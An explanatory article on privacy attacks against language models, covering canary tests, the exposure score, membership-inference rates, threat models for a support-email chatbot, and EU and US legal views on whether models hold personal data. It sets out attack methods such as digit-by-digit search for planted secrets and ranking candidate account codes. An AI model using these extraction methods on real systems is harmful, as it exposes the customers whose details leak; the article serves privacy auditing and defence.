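# Training-data extraction and membership inference in language models: what canary experiments show about real privacy risk

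## What memorization and leakage mean for a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, some of which contains names, phone numbers, account details and private correspondence. Training-data leakage is the disclosure of this material through the trained model. It takes two main forms. The model can output a passage from its training data, or its behaviour can reveal that a particular document was in that data. Researchers call an attempt at the first *extraction* and an attempt at the second *membership inference*.

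Developers often test for leakage by planting invented secrets, called *canaries*, in the training data and trying to recover or detect them afterwards. In an early demonstration, reported in *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits of the number, the network filled in the rest.

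*Natural records* are those that were in the data anyway, and they matter to real people in a way that canaries don't. It is unsettled how well the memorization and leakage of canaries predict those of natural records. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) call this inference uncertain in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, and their own experiments use canaries.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

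Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" gets 0.77.

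Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. Suppose the next token, "fish", gets 0.90. The probability that the opening continues with "all the fish" is then

0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.305

Products like this shrink fast (fifty tokens with probability 0.90 each give about 0.005), so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The *log-likelihood* of the three tokens is the sum of the natural logarithms of their probabilities, −0.82 − 0.26 − 0.11 = −1.19. The *loss* is the negative of the log-likelihood, usually averaged over the tokens, which here gives 1.19 / 3 ≈ 0.40. *Perplexity* is e raised to the average loss. It is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Here it is about 1.49, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among one and a half equally likely tokens.

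For a given text, high probability, high log-likelihood, low loss and low perplexity all mean the same thing, and papers use the terms interchangeably. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that split text the same way. The "log-perplexity" in Carlini and colleagues is the sum of the tokens' negative base-2 log-probabilities, not their average. "All the fish" scores about 1.71 bits on that scale.

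### Training a model and getting text out of it

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, the *weights*, to lower the loss, which means giving a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in the training texts. In *pretraining*, an algorithm does this over billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Most of the gain carries over to other texts of the same kind, which is what makes the model useful, but some of it is specific to the training texts.

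*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, more specialised collection, such as a company's support tickets. When the aim is to teach the model to respond to requests, the loss usually covers only the response. The request still influences the prediction, as Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, but the training doesn't directly raise the probability of the request itself. For example, it directly raises the probability of a phone number in the agent's reply, but not of the same number in the customer's question.

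Software generates text by picking one token at each step, which is called *decoding*. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The difference matters a good deal for leakage. If "all", "the" and "fish" are each the top choice at their step, greedy decoding outputs "all the fish" every time, although the phrase has a probability of only 0.305. Greedy decoding never produces a continuation that starts with "the", although sampling does so a third of the time.

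### Memorization as a comparison

A model has *memorized* a training text if it gives that text a higher probability than it would have given had the text not been in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, write the comparison as a subtraction:

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

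Testing whether a model memorized a particular page requires comparing it with a model trained without that page. For example, a model that assigns a high probability to Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" was presumably trained on many web pages that contain it. Retraining without one of those pages would hardly change the probability, so the high probability is no evidence that the model memorized that page.

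Some tests would flag the line as memorized even if it had never appeared in the training data. One published method counts a quotation as memorized if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly relaxed version on Meta's Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky line. They then found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. That prompt contained several of Brunson's own words. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this test can't show whether it did.

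Even a low probability can be strong evidence that a model has memorized a random number, such as an account number. Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the financial news they used to train a network. The trained network gave it a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits, a probability of about 1 in 25,000. Without the planted sentence, a model could do no better than about one in a billion on nine random digits. The next most probable candidate, which differed in one digit, was about fifteen times less likely. Their score for canaries, *exposure*, is based on ranking candidates by probability in this way.

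A model can also give a number high probability simply because the number is in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from after its training cutoff. A tester who tried only the first group might have reported extensive memorization.

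Measuring the second term properly requires training models without the text, which takes a lot of computation. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. They then compared the share of tokens that the two groups predicted correctly. The difference was largest for tables, multilingual pages and text in capitals. For one all-capitals news item, it was 65 percentage points. For near-identical stock-market notices produced from a template, it was under 4 points.

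That low score for duplicated text is correct under the definition but understates the privacy risk. If ten web pages list the same person's phone number, removing one of them changes little, so each page looks unmemorized even though the model gives the number to anyone who asks. Because the number is exposed whichever page it came from, a sensible privacy test removes every copy. For a secret with a *repetition count* of ten, it compares a model trained on all ten copies with one trained on none.

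Nobody retrains a production model once per record. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) used 50 additional training runs to check 50 passages, for a model with only 124 million parameters (weights). It proposes a substitute that needs less computation, which compares the probability of a passage's ending after its own opening with the probability of the same ending after many unrelated openings. For example, "John Doe" is a likely ending for "The murder was committed by", but also for many other sentences. By this measure, in the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an older criterion labels as memorized could simply be common. The substitute agreed fairly well with retraining on the 50 passages (a correlation of 0.71), but the sample is small, and the range is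 better treated as a warning about older counts than as a precise correction.

Another way to save computation is to train just two models, each on a random half of the data, and use each as the *reference model* for the other. According to *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing memorization, estimates from such pairs are correct on average, but the estimate from any single pair is noisy. A method that requires no extra training is to compare the text with *matched controls*, which are similar texts that were not in the training data.

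### What the attacker holds and what the attacker learns

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. Extraction means getting the model to output a text it has memorized. A model can memorize a text and never output it under any prompt an attacker would think to try, so a failed extraction does not show that the text was not memorized.

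A successful extraction attack, unlike membership inference, gives the attacker part of the record that they did not already have. For example, one canary from Schwarzschild and colleagues is an email from an invented person, Noel Adler, with an address and a four-digit code at the bottom. An attacker might know the name and address and want the code. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, set up the same kind of attack by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checking whether it completes the next ten.

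A membership-inference attacker already has the entire email, including the code, and learns only whether it was in the training data. This is mostly harmless for a public web page, but if a model was fine-tuned on an HIV clinic's records, learning that a person's record was in the training data amounts to learning their diagnosis.

Mitchell and colleagues describe membership inference as easier than extraction, which makes sense because the attacker has much less to find out. However, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between the success of the two attacks. A low membership score is therefore a poor reason to declare a record safe from extraction.

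### Counting hits and false alarms

A membership attack gives each text a score and flags the texts that score above some threshold. Mitchell and colleagues use a simple score, the text's log-likelihood under the fine-tuned model minus its log-likelihood under the same model before fine-tuning. The subtraction corrects for how predictable the text already was. To grade the attack, a tester needs texts that were in the training data (*members*) and texts that were not (*non-members*). The invented counts below show one attack's results on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members at three thresholds.

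| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 5% | 1% |
| Middling | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 40% | 20% |
| Loose | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 80% | 60% |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the attack catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold raises both. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the *area under the curve* (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect attack gets 1. Joining the points from the table's three rows with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.64.

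That figure is realistic for pretrained models. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, and a strong attack scored below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

AUC has a weakness as a measure of privacy because it gives weight to thresholds that no attacker would use. A threshold that flags 60% of non-members is almost useless to an attacker. Many researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate such as 1%, shown in the top row of the table. Even that figure makes the attack look more reliable than it is if members are rare. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 members mixed in with 100,000 non-members. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack flags 50 members and 1,000 non-members, so fewer than one in twenty flagged documents is a member.

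### Why developers plant secrets

Each of these measurements requires knowledge that a developer rarely has about natural records. Sensitive details are scattered through millions of documents, and as Schwarzschild and colleagues note, the data's owner may not know which records are most at risk or how to find out. Developers also usually don't know how often a given detail occurs, since copies can differ slightly in wording, or what probability the model would have given it without training on it. With a canary, the developer chooses the secret, how many times it is repeated and where it appears in the training data. If the secret is a random four-digit code, a model that never trained on it has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it, and the developer doesn't need to retrain the model to establish that. Developers can also read and repeat canaries without exposing any user, which they could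 not do with real emails. Mitchell and colleagues insert 3,000 canaries and hold back another 3,000 from the same source, so they know which texts the model trained on.

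## Deciding which attacker to test against

A canary test simulates a particular attacker, and the same language model can pass against one attacker and fail against another. A *threat model* describes what the attacker can access, what they already know and what they want.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its old support emails and opens it to customers as a chat assistant. The emails contain names, phone numbers and six-digit account codes. Before planting canaries, the company has to decide whether it is worried about a bored customer, a fraudster with one victim in mind, or someone who steals a copy of the model.

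### What the attacker can see and already knows

The weakest attacker has no access to the model and sees only synthetic text the model produced, such as artificial support emails that a company publishes for software developers. This attacker can't choose a prompt, so auditing released text requires differently designed canaries.

A customer using a chat window chooses the prompts but sees only the replies. The customer can estimate how probable a reply is by asking the same question repeatedly, but this is slow. The random number that Carlini and colleagues planted in financial news had a probability of about 1 in 25,000, so someone sampling from that network would need about 25,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. An attacker who can read token probabilities can get that probability from a single query.

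*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who can see the model's output probabilities but not its weights or training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for an attacker who can query the model and observe its outputs, and its definition doesn't mention probabilities. A reader therefore can't tell from the term alone whether a result applies to an attacker using a chat window.

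An attacker with the weights can compute the probability the model assigns to any text, with no query limit or output filter. They can also train the model further.

An attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as their access. An attacker who knows nothing about the training data has to take whatever the model produces, while one who knows a name can ask about that person. Al Sahili and colleagues assume an attacker who knows much more than a name. Their attacker has the 50 tokens that come before the target text and tries to produce the next 50 exactly. With support emails, an attacker is quite likely to know the words before an account code but not the code, because the company's replies follow a template. Anyone who has received one reply knows the wording of the others, apart from the customer's name and code. Experiments on the Hubble models, which researchers trained with planted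 records, compare attackers who know different amounts about the same person.

Two other kinds of knowledge help an attacker who can read probabilities. The first is a list of candidates. For a six-digit code, the list of all million possibilities costs nothing, and the attacker only has to rank them. The second is a reference model. If the company started from a public model, the attacker can simply download that one. (A study of OLMo 2 compares four kinds of reference model.)

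A threat model also needs to specify the resources an attack requires, which Cooper treats as an important part of the model. For example, a script can make the 25,000 attempts described above overnight, but a person typing into a chat window can't. The company might notice either attacker.

### What the attacker wants and who gets hurt

Some attackers try to extract any training text they can, which Al Sahili and colleagues consider easier than extracting a particular text. The victim is whoever's details the model happens to output. The attacker's difficulty is telling real details from invented ones, since a model trained on many phone numbers can also produce plausible numbers that belong to nobody. Makhlouf and colleagues count the distinct phone numbers and email addresses in the output, then count how many also occur in the training data. An outsider can't make the second count, but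 can call a phone number to check whether it is real.

Al Sahili and colleagues regard a memorized text as more worrying the fewer training documents contain it. That makes sense for a software licence that appears on ten thousand web pages, but it works badly for support emails, where every message in a long thread may repeat the customer's signature. A private phone number can easily appear twenty times this way.

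Other attackers want a specific detail about one person. A fraudster with an account code may be able to take over the account. A violent former partner with a phone number can reach someone who changed their number to avoid them. A model can also reveal personal details it never memorized, for example by inferring a customer's age from the way they write. Makhlouf and colleagues classify this separately, as *attribute inference*. It can do just as much harm, but a canary with a random secret doesn't measure it, because the rest of the text contains no clues to the secret.

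Revealing that a document was in the training data is harmful when the whole collection has something sensitive in common, as with the HIV clinic's records, even if the document itself contains no secret. Learning that someone emailed a support line reveals a good deal about them if the line gives debt advice, but almost nothing if it belongs to a broadband company. The attacker also needs to have the email already, which rules out most strangers.

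Learning that a public web page was in the training data reveals nothing new about the person it describes, but the developer still has legal duties. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to scraping that collects personal data.

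Membership of a whole collection is easier to establish than membership of one document, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and members score on average 0.3 standard deviations higher than non-members. For one document, this gives an AUC of about 0.58, little better than guessing. If the scores are independent, the average over 100 member documents is three standard errors above the average for non-members, which is strong evidence. The "attacker" may well be the injured party, such as a newspaper trying to prove that a developer used its archive. But one customer's forty emails are also a collection, so a weak result on single emails offers little reassurance about a customer who wrote often.

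### Three threat models for the support emails

The company could write down its three worries as follows. For each one, it plants canaries that look like support emails and contain invented names, numbers and codes.

| Attacker | Access | Prior knowledge | Goal | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored customer | Chat replies | Nothing about other customers | Anyone's phone number or code | Send thousands of varied prompts to the live assistant and search the replies for planted details |
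| Fraudster | Token probabilities, through an interface for business customers | The victim's name and the reply template | The victim's account code | Fill in the template with a canary's name and rank the planted code among all million codes |
| Contractor who copied the model | Weights | The full text of an email, and the public model the company started from | Whether that email was in the training data | Score planted canaries and similar ones held back from training, and report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |

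The test for the bored customer should run on the live assistant with its filters on, because that is what the customer uses. The assistant may also look customers up in a database, so a real phone number in a reply doesn't show that the model memorized it. Canaries avoid this confusion if the company plants them only in the training emails.

A test that checks only whether the model outputs the code would miss a serious leak to the fraudster. If the right code ranks fourth out of a million and the login page allows five attempts, the fraudster gets into the account even if the model never outputs the code.

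The contractor's test can't replace the fraudster's, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction. A company that can run only one extraction test could assume a fraudster who has the weights as well as the template. If the planted codes then rank no better than chance, a fraudster running the same attack with less access would do no better. If they rank high, the company still has to find out whether anyone could exploit the leak through the interfaces it offers.

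### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a company has a strong incentive to argue that its model is anonymous. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether every finished model trained on personal data is anonymous. The board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and regulators have to decide case by case. A model designed to supply personal data about the people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

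For other models, the board sets a test with two parts. Both of these likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- that someone obtains it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The regulator has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or by anyone else. Relevant factors include the setting in which the company releases the model, the extra information an attacker may have, the time and money needed to get more, and the available technology. Together, these factors are close to a threat model, which the board wants companies to document, along with who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

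The board accepts that an internal model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one, but it also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model and access by people who were never supposed to have it. A filter on the chat assistant may make queries less likely to bring out personal data without reducing the risk of extraction from the weights. If the support company tests only its chat window, it has not examined the part of the legal question that concerns direct access to the model.

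The "for any data subject" standard is hard to meet because most tests measure an average. Suppose the company plants 3,000 canaries and extracts none. Even if real records behaved exactly like the canaries, this result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an extraction rate of up to about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the emails come from 200,000 customers, about 200 people could be exposed. The board doesn't define "insignificant" numerically, so the company can't tell in advance how many canaries would be enough. The board also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

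In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about data stripped of direct identifiers, that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted this approach in draft guidelines meant to replace the regulators' 2014 opinion on anonymisation (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026 (EDPB, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, 2026).

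If regulators apply the same reasoning to model weights, the answer may depend on who holds the model and what it outputs. A stranger can't identify a customer from a bare account code, but the support company can look up its owner. Anyone can identify a customer from a name next to a phone number. The ruling would therefore do little to help the company, which still has the emails and the customer database.

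### Whether a model stores personal data

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, Stout (2026) argues that treating a model as a store of personal data rests on a bad analogy. A model's weights hold probabilities of token sequences rather than records that someone can look up. Models seldom reproduce their training text. When tests gave recent large models a snippet of that text, the models continued with the original words in roughly 1% to 4% of cases. Much of what looks like personal data in a model's output is invented.

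According to Stout, the US federal statutes on health, credit, children's, financial and video-rental records regulate what particular businesses do with identifiable information, and none of them treats a model's weights as a record. California's broader privacy law doesn't expressly do so either. Stout concludes that liability should depend on what a model discloses, and that regulating the weights would hold back useful technology for little gain in privacy.

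The legal survey covers only the US, so it doesn't settle the European question. The argument from rarity is also weaker than it looks, because the 1% to 4% figure is an average for ordinary text. Stout acknowledges that such tests don't show whether someone could extract sensitive personal information. Stout also finds that memorization is concentrated in repeated text and templated contact lines, and a support inbox contains a lot of both. The brief classes phone numbers as predictable text with few plausible continuations, but only the words before the number are predictable. The code itself is random, so if a model gives the right code a much higher probability than the alternatives, without having it in the prompt, it almost certainly learned it in training.

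Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, agree that a model isn't arranged like a database and that nobody can usually say which weights hold a given text, but they maintain that a memorized text is still stored in the weights. When they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The snippet didn't contain the rest of the book, so that text must have come from the model. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, but Lemley and Cooper don't take that failure as proof that the model memorized none of it.

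Part of the disagreement is over the word "memorization". Stout uses it for the reproduction of training text in a model's output, so text that nobody has extracted doesn't count as memorized. Lemley and Cooper use it for a property of the model. The difference matters most after a failed attack. Stout has a point that an account code that never leaves the weights hurts nobody. But new extraction methods keep recovering text that older ones missed, and once other people have copies of the weights, the company can't take them back. Both sides accept that safeguards on deployed systems reduce extraction but have not ended it.

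Courts have so far disagreed on a similar question in copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of Getty's photographs. The Munich decision is under appeal. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only when the work is easy to extract.

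Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data. The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and its test depends on whether someone could obtain that information by reasonable means. If a fraudster can use the support company's model to narrow a million account codes down to five, it hardly matters under that test whether the model resembles a database.

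## Inserting a canary and measuring exposure

Carlini and colleagues designed the standard canary test for an attacker who can query a model many times and see its output probabilities. It has five steps:

1. Fix a format with a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Draw a secret at random from all the values that could fill the gap, each with the same chance.
3. Insert the completed sentence into the training data a chosen number of times.
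4. Train the model with the same settings as the final product, because different settings can change how much it memorizes.
5. Fill the gap with every possible value, compute the model's probability for each version, and find the rank of the planted one.

For the support company, the format would be its reply template, and the secret would be an account code. Choosing the surrounding text is a separate question.

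### Turning a rank into a score

The formula for exposure is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Halving the rank adds one to the score. For a four-digit code, which has 10,000 candidates, it works out as follows.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 2,500 | 2 | 25% |
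| 5,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

The formula comes from counting guesses. An attacker who tries the 10,000 codes in random order needs about 5,000 attempts on average. Trying them in order of the model's probabilities takes as many attempts as the code's rank. At rank 100, access to the model cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 50, and log₂(50) is 5.64. Carlini and colleagues added one to the logarithm to simplify the formula, which gives 6.64.

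The highest possible exposure score depends on the number of candidates. It is 13.29 for four digits, 19.93 for six and about 29.9 for nine, so scores for different formats aren't directly comparable. A four-digit code with a score of 13.29 ranks first, but a six-digit code with the same score ranks 100th. The fraudster with five login attempts can guess a six-digit code only if it ranks fifth or better, which requires a score of at least 17.6.

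### Why small scores mean nothing

If a model never trained on a randomly drawn code, the code is equally likely to have any rank. Half of such codes have an exposure of 1 or more, a quarter have 2 or more, and an eighth have 3 or more. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculates that the median is 1 but the average is about 1.44, because a few codes rank very high by luck, and therefore prefers the median. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bank customers' queries without any canaries, and the codes they would have planted had a median exposure of 0.98, almost exactly the predicted value.

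Small differences in a single canary's exposure score can be due to chance. Carlini and colleagues trained models with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what training produces. Exposure fell from 31.0 to between 1.1 and 3.2 across six levels of strictness. That drop is clear, but the differences among the six scores are not meaningful. One of the stricter settings scored 2.3 and a looser one 1.8, but a model that had never trained on the canary would score 2.3 or more about one time in five.

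Small scores become informative when there are many canaries. One canary could easily have an exposure of 3 by luck, but a median of 3 across 64 canaries would be very unlikely by chance if their scores are roughly independent.

### When there are too many candidates to list

Carlini and colleagues scored all one billion nine-digit numbers. They estimated that doing the same for 16-digit credit card numbers would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor. Two shortcuts avoid scoring every number, and *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes both.

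The simpler method is to score a random sample of the alternatives and measure what share score at least as well as the planted secret. This works until the secret beats the whole sample. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, planted codes such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, a format with 2⁴³ possible values, or about 8.8 trillion. They ranked each planted code against 19,999 random decoys, so the highest possible score was log₂(20,000), or 14.29, whereas first place in the full set would score 43. At 95% confidence, a code that beats every decoy could still rank below about 3 in 20,000 of all possible codes, or 1.3 billion. An attacker working down the full ranking might have to try that many before reaching the planted one.

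The other shortcut is to extrapolate, as Carlini (2019) does in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*. The tester scores a sample of alternatives, fits a lopsided bell curve (a skew-normal distribution) to their log-perplexities, and computes how much of the curve lies below the planted secret's log-perplexity. In the nine-digit experiment, a statistical test on a million samples found no mismatch between the curve and the data. That supports the fit in the middle of the curve, but the estimate depends on the extreme tail, where there may be no samples. The estimate also has no upper limit, so a nine-digit number can get an estimated exposure of 33 although the true maximum is 29.9.

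### Why a model may not output a secret that ranks first

Although 281265017 ranked first, the network didn't produce it when prompted with "The random number is". The most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong. Carlini reports that when the prompt also included the first four digits, "2812", the network completed the other five correctly.

A planted code can be the one the model finds most likely even if greedy decoding doesn't output it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planted code is the two-digit number 28. The model gives 0 a probability of 0.30 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.20. After 0, all ten digits are equally likely, so each code that starts with 0 has a probability of 0.03. After 2, the digit 8 has a probability of 0.90, so 28 has a probability of 0.18. The planted code ranks first by a wide margin, but greedy decoding misses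 it because it picks 0 as the first digit.

Exposure also excludes any continuation that isn't a candidate, and a model might be far more likely to continue the sentence with a word than with any number. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore check separately whether greedy decoding produces the code.

An attacker who can see probabilities can do better than greedy decoding. The search algorithm in *The Secret Sharer* builds numbers digit by digit, always extending the partial number with the highest probability. In the two-digit example, it would start with 0, find that every continuation drops to 0.03, go back to 2 and find 28. For the nine-digit canary, it needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on networks that had memorized the canary to different degrees. The attack always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never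 succeeded when it was below 31.

That result links exposure to a real attack, but under conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker has to know the words around the secret and its format. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that deployed models usually return only their most likely output.

### What the first experiments found

The 2018 experiments used small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. The one trained on financial news had about 600,000 parameters, and the nine-digit number ranked first after appearing just once in the training data. A network trained to translate English into Vietnamese ranked a planted social security number well above chance after one copy and fully memorized it after four.

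Training for too long did not cause the memorization. In one experiment, exposure peaked at the tenth pass through the data, when the network's loss on new text was lowest. (In the recent fine-tuning experiments in *TRAP*, by contrast, memorization kept rising well past that point.) Standard techniques against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not prevent memorization.

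The largest test was on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its network trained on billions of word sequences from millions of users' messages. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries of five or seven random words. They assumed the attacker knew the first two and last two words, which left one or three to guess. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorization, and inserting a canary 10,000 times raised its exposure only to 10.

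The paper describes the canary with 10,000 copies as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase. Strictly, an exposure of 10 measures rank, and means that about one alternative in a thousand was at least as probable. If three words were secret and the vocabulary had 20,000 words, that would leave eight billion phrases for an attacker to try. This is good evidence that Smart Compose was unlikely to reveal random words. The paper draws a broader conclusion, that such testing, together with limits on how much the model learns from any small group of users, can ensure that no one's private phrases are at risk. The evidence for that is weaker because real phrases aren't random words.

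Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that nobody had planted, using emails from the American energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. For each employee who had sent at least one social security or credit card number, they trained a separate network on that person's messages. They scored ten such numbers from six people, and their search recovered three within hours. Two were credit card numbers, with estimated exposures of 52 and 48, and the third was a social security number, with 32. The other seven scored between 10 and 36. How much a given exposure narrows the search depends on the number of candidates. The credit card number that scored 36 had a higher exposure than the recovered social security number, but with 16 digits to guess, that score still leaves roughly 145,000 candidates ahead of the right one.

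The researchers ran the attack on their own machines, where they could send queries in large batches. An outsider querying a remote service would probably need much longer.

### Reading exposure as a membership test

Exposure measures how well an attacker could guess a secret, but Jagielski shows that the same numbers also describe a membership-inference attack. Take the loss of the canary with the median exposure as the threshold, and flag every text with a lower loss. By construction, this flags half of the canaries, so the true-positive rate is 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of unplanted alternatives that it flags, which is approximately

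false-positive rate = 2^(−median exposure)

At a median exposure of 1, an attack that catches half of the members has a false-positive rate of 50%, so it is no better than guessing. At a median of 6.64, it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members, which is a serious leak even though the score is only half the maximum for a four-digit code.

The median is a poor measure of the worst cases, because a model could memorize a few canaries completely and leave most at chance level while the median barely changed. If there are enough canaries, Jagielski recommends also using a stricter threshold, which flags fewer canaries but almost no alternatives.

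The two rates can also show that a privacy guarantee is false. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that the true-positive rate be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, where a smaller ε (epsilon) is a stricter limit. Substituting the two rates above gives

ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

A median exposure of 6.64 means that ε is at least 3.9, so a developer who promised an ε of 1 has made a mistake. This calculation assumes one copy of each canary. If the tester inserted 16 copies of each, the bound is 16 times smaller, or 0.24. The tester also has to allow for sampling error, since both rates are estimates from a limited number of texts.

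### What the random draw secures

A language model may rank codes such as 1234 and 1999 highly without having trained on any canary, because they are common in ordinary text. This preference would ruin the test if a person had picked the secret, but a random draw is equally likely to select any code.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, turn this into a short proof. However a model ranks 10,000 codes, only 100 can be in its top 100. If the model trained without the planted code, and that code was drawn at random from the 10,000, it has at most a 1% chance of being in the top 100. The tester therefore knows the false-positive rate without training a second model. The 9,999 unplanted codes are perfectly matched controls because only the random draw distinguishes them from the planted one.

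The proof also requires that the choice of secret does not affect the rest of the training data. For a news site, Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in a page's code, where a web crawler will collect it but no reader is likely to quote it.

Natural records almost never have controls like these. If a newspaper compares an article with ones it published after the model's training cutoff, the newer articles mention later events. If it uses unpublished drafts instead, those are usually less polished. Even an ideal set of alternatives can fail. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, and Harry Potter could just as easily have been Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the published text a higher probability than the Osborne version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter.

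Some real records contain randomly generated strings, but many numbers that look random have a structure. When Enron employees wrote their emails, the first three digits of an American social security number depended on where the person had applied for it. A model that learned those digits from other numbers in the emails would rank the right number in the top thousandth of candidates without having memorized it, which gives an exposure of about 10 or more. One of the Enron social security numbers had an exposure of exactly 10.

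## Choosing the canary's text

The company picks the planted code at random, but someone still has to write the email around it. The wording matters even more in a membership test, because the attacker tries to detect the whole canary. Mitchell and colleagues at Google compared six kinds of text, two of which come from earlier work. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) proposed rare token pairs. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) proposed an ordinary opening with an unlikely ending.

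| Kind of canary | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "kettle Ost }; ively parse", and so on for 60 tokens |
| Filled template | A note from Kim Wells, a 55-year-old clinical embryologist, with an invented address and phone number |
| Held-out real email | A real customer's complaint about a router, which the company had set aside before training |
| Rare token pair | "marzipan carburettor", if the training data contains both words but never side by side |
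| Ordinary opening, unlikely ending | A film review that turns into "Embed from Getty Images Embed from Getty Images" |
| Text sampled at high temperature | An email about wood exports that falls apart into several languages |

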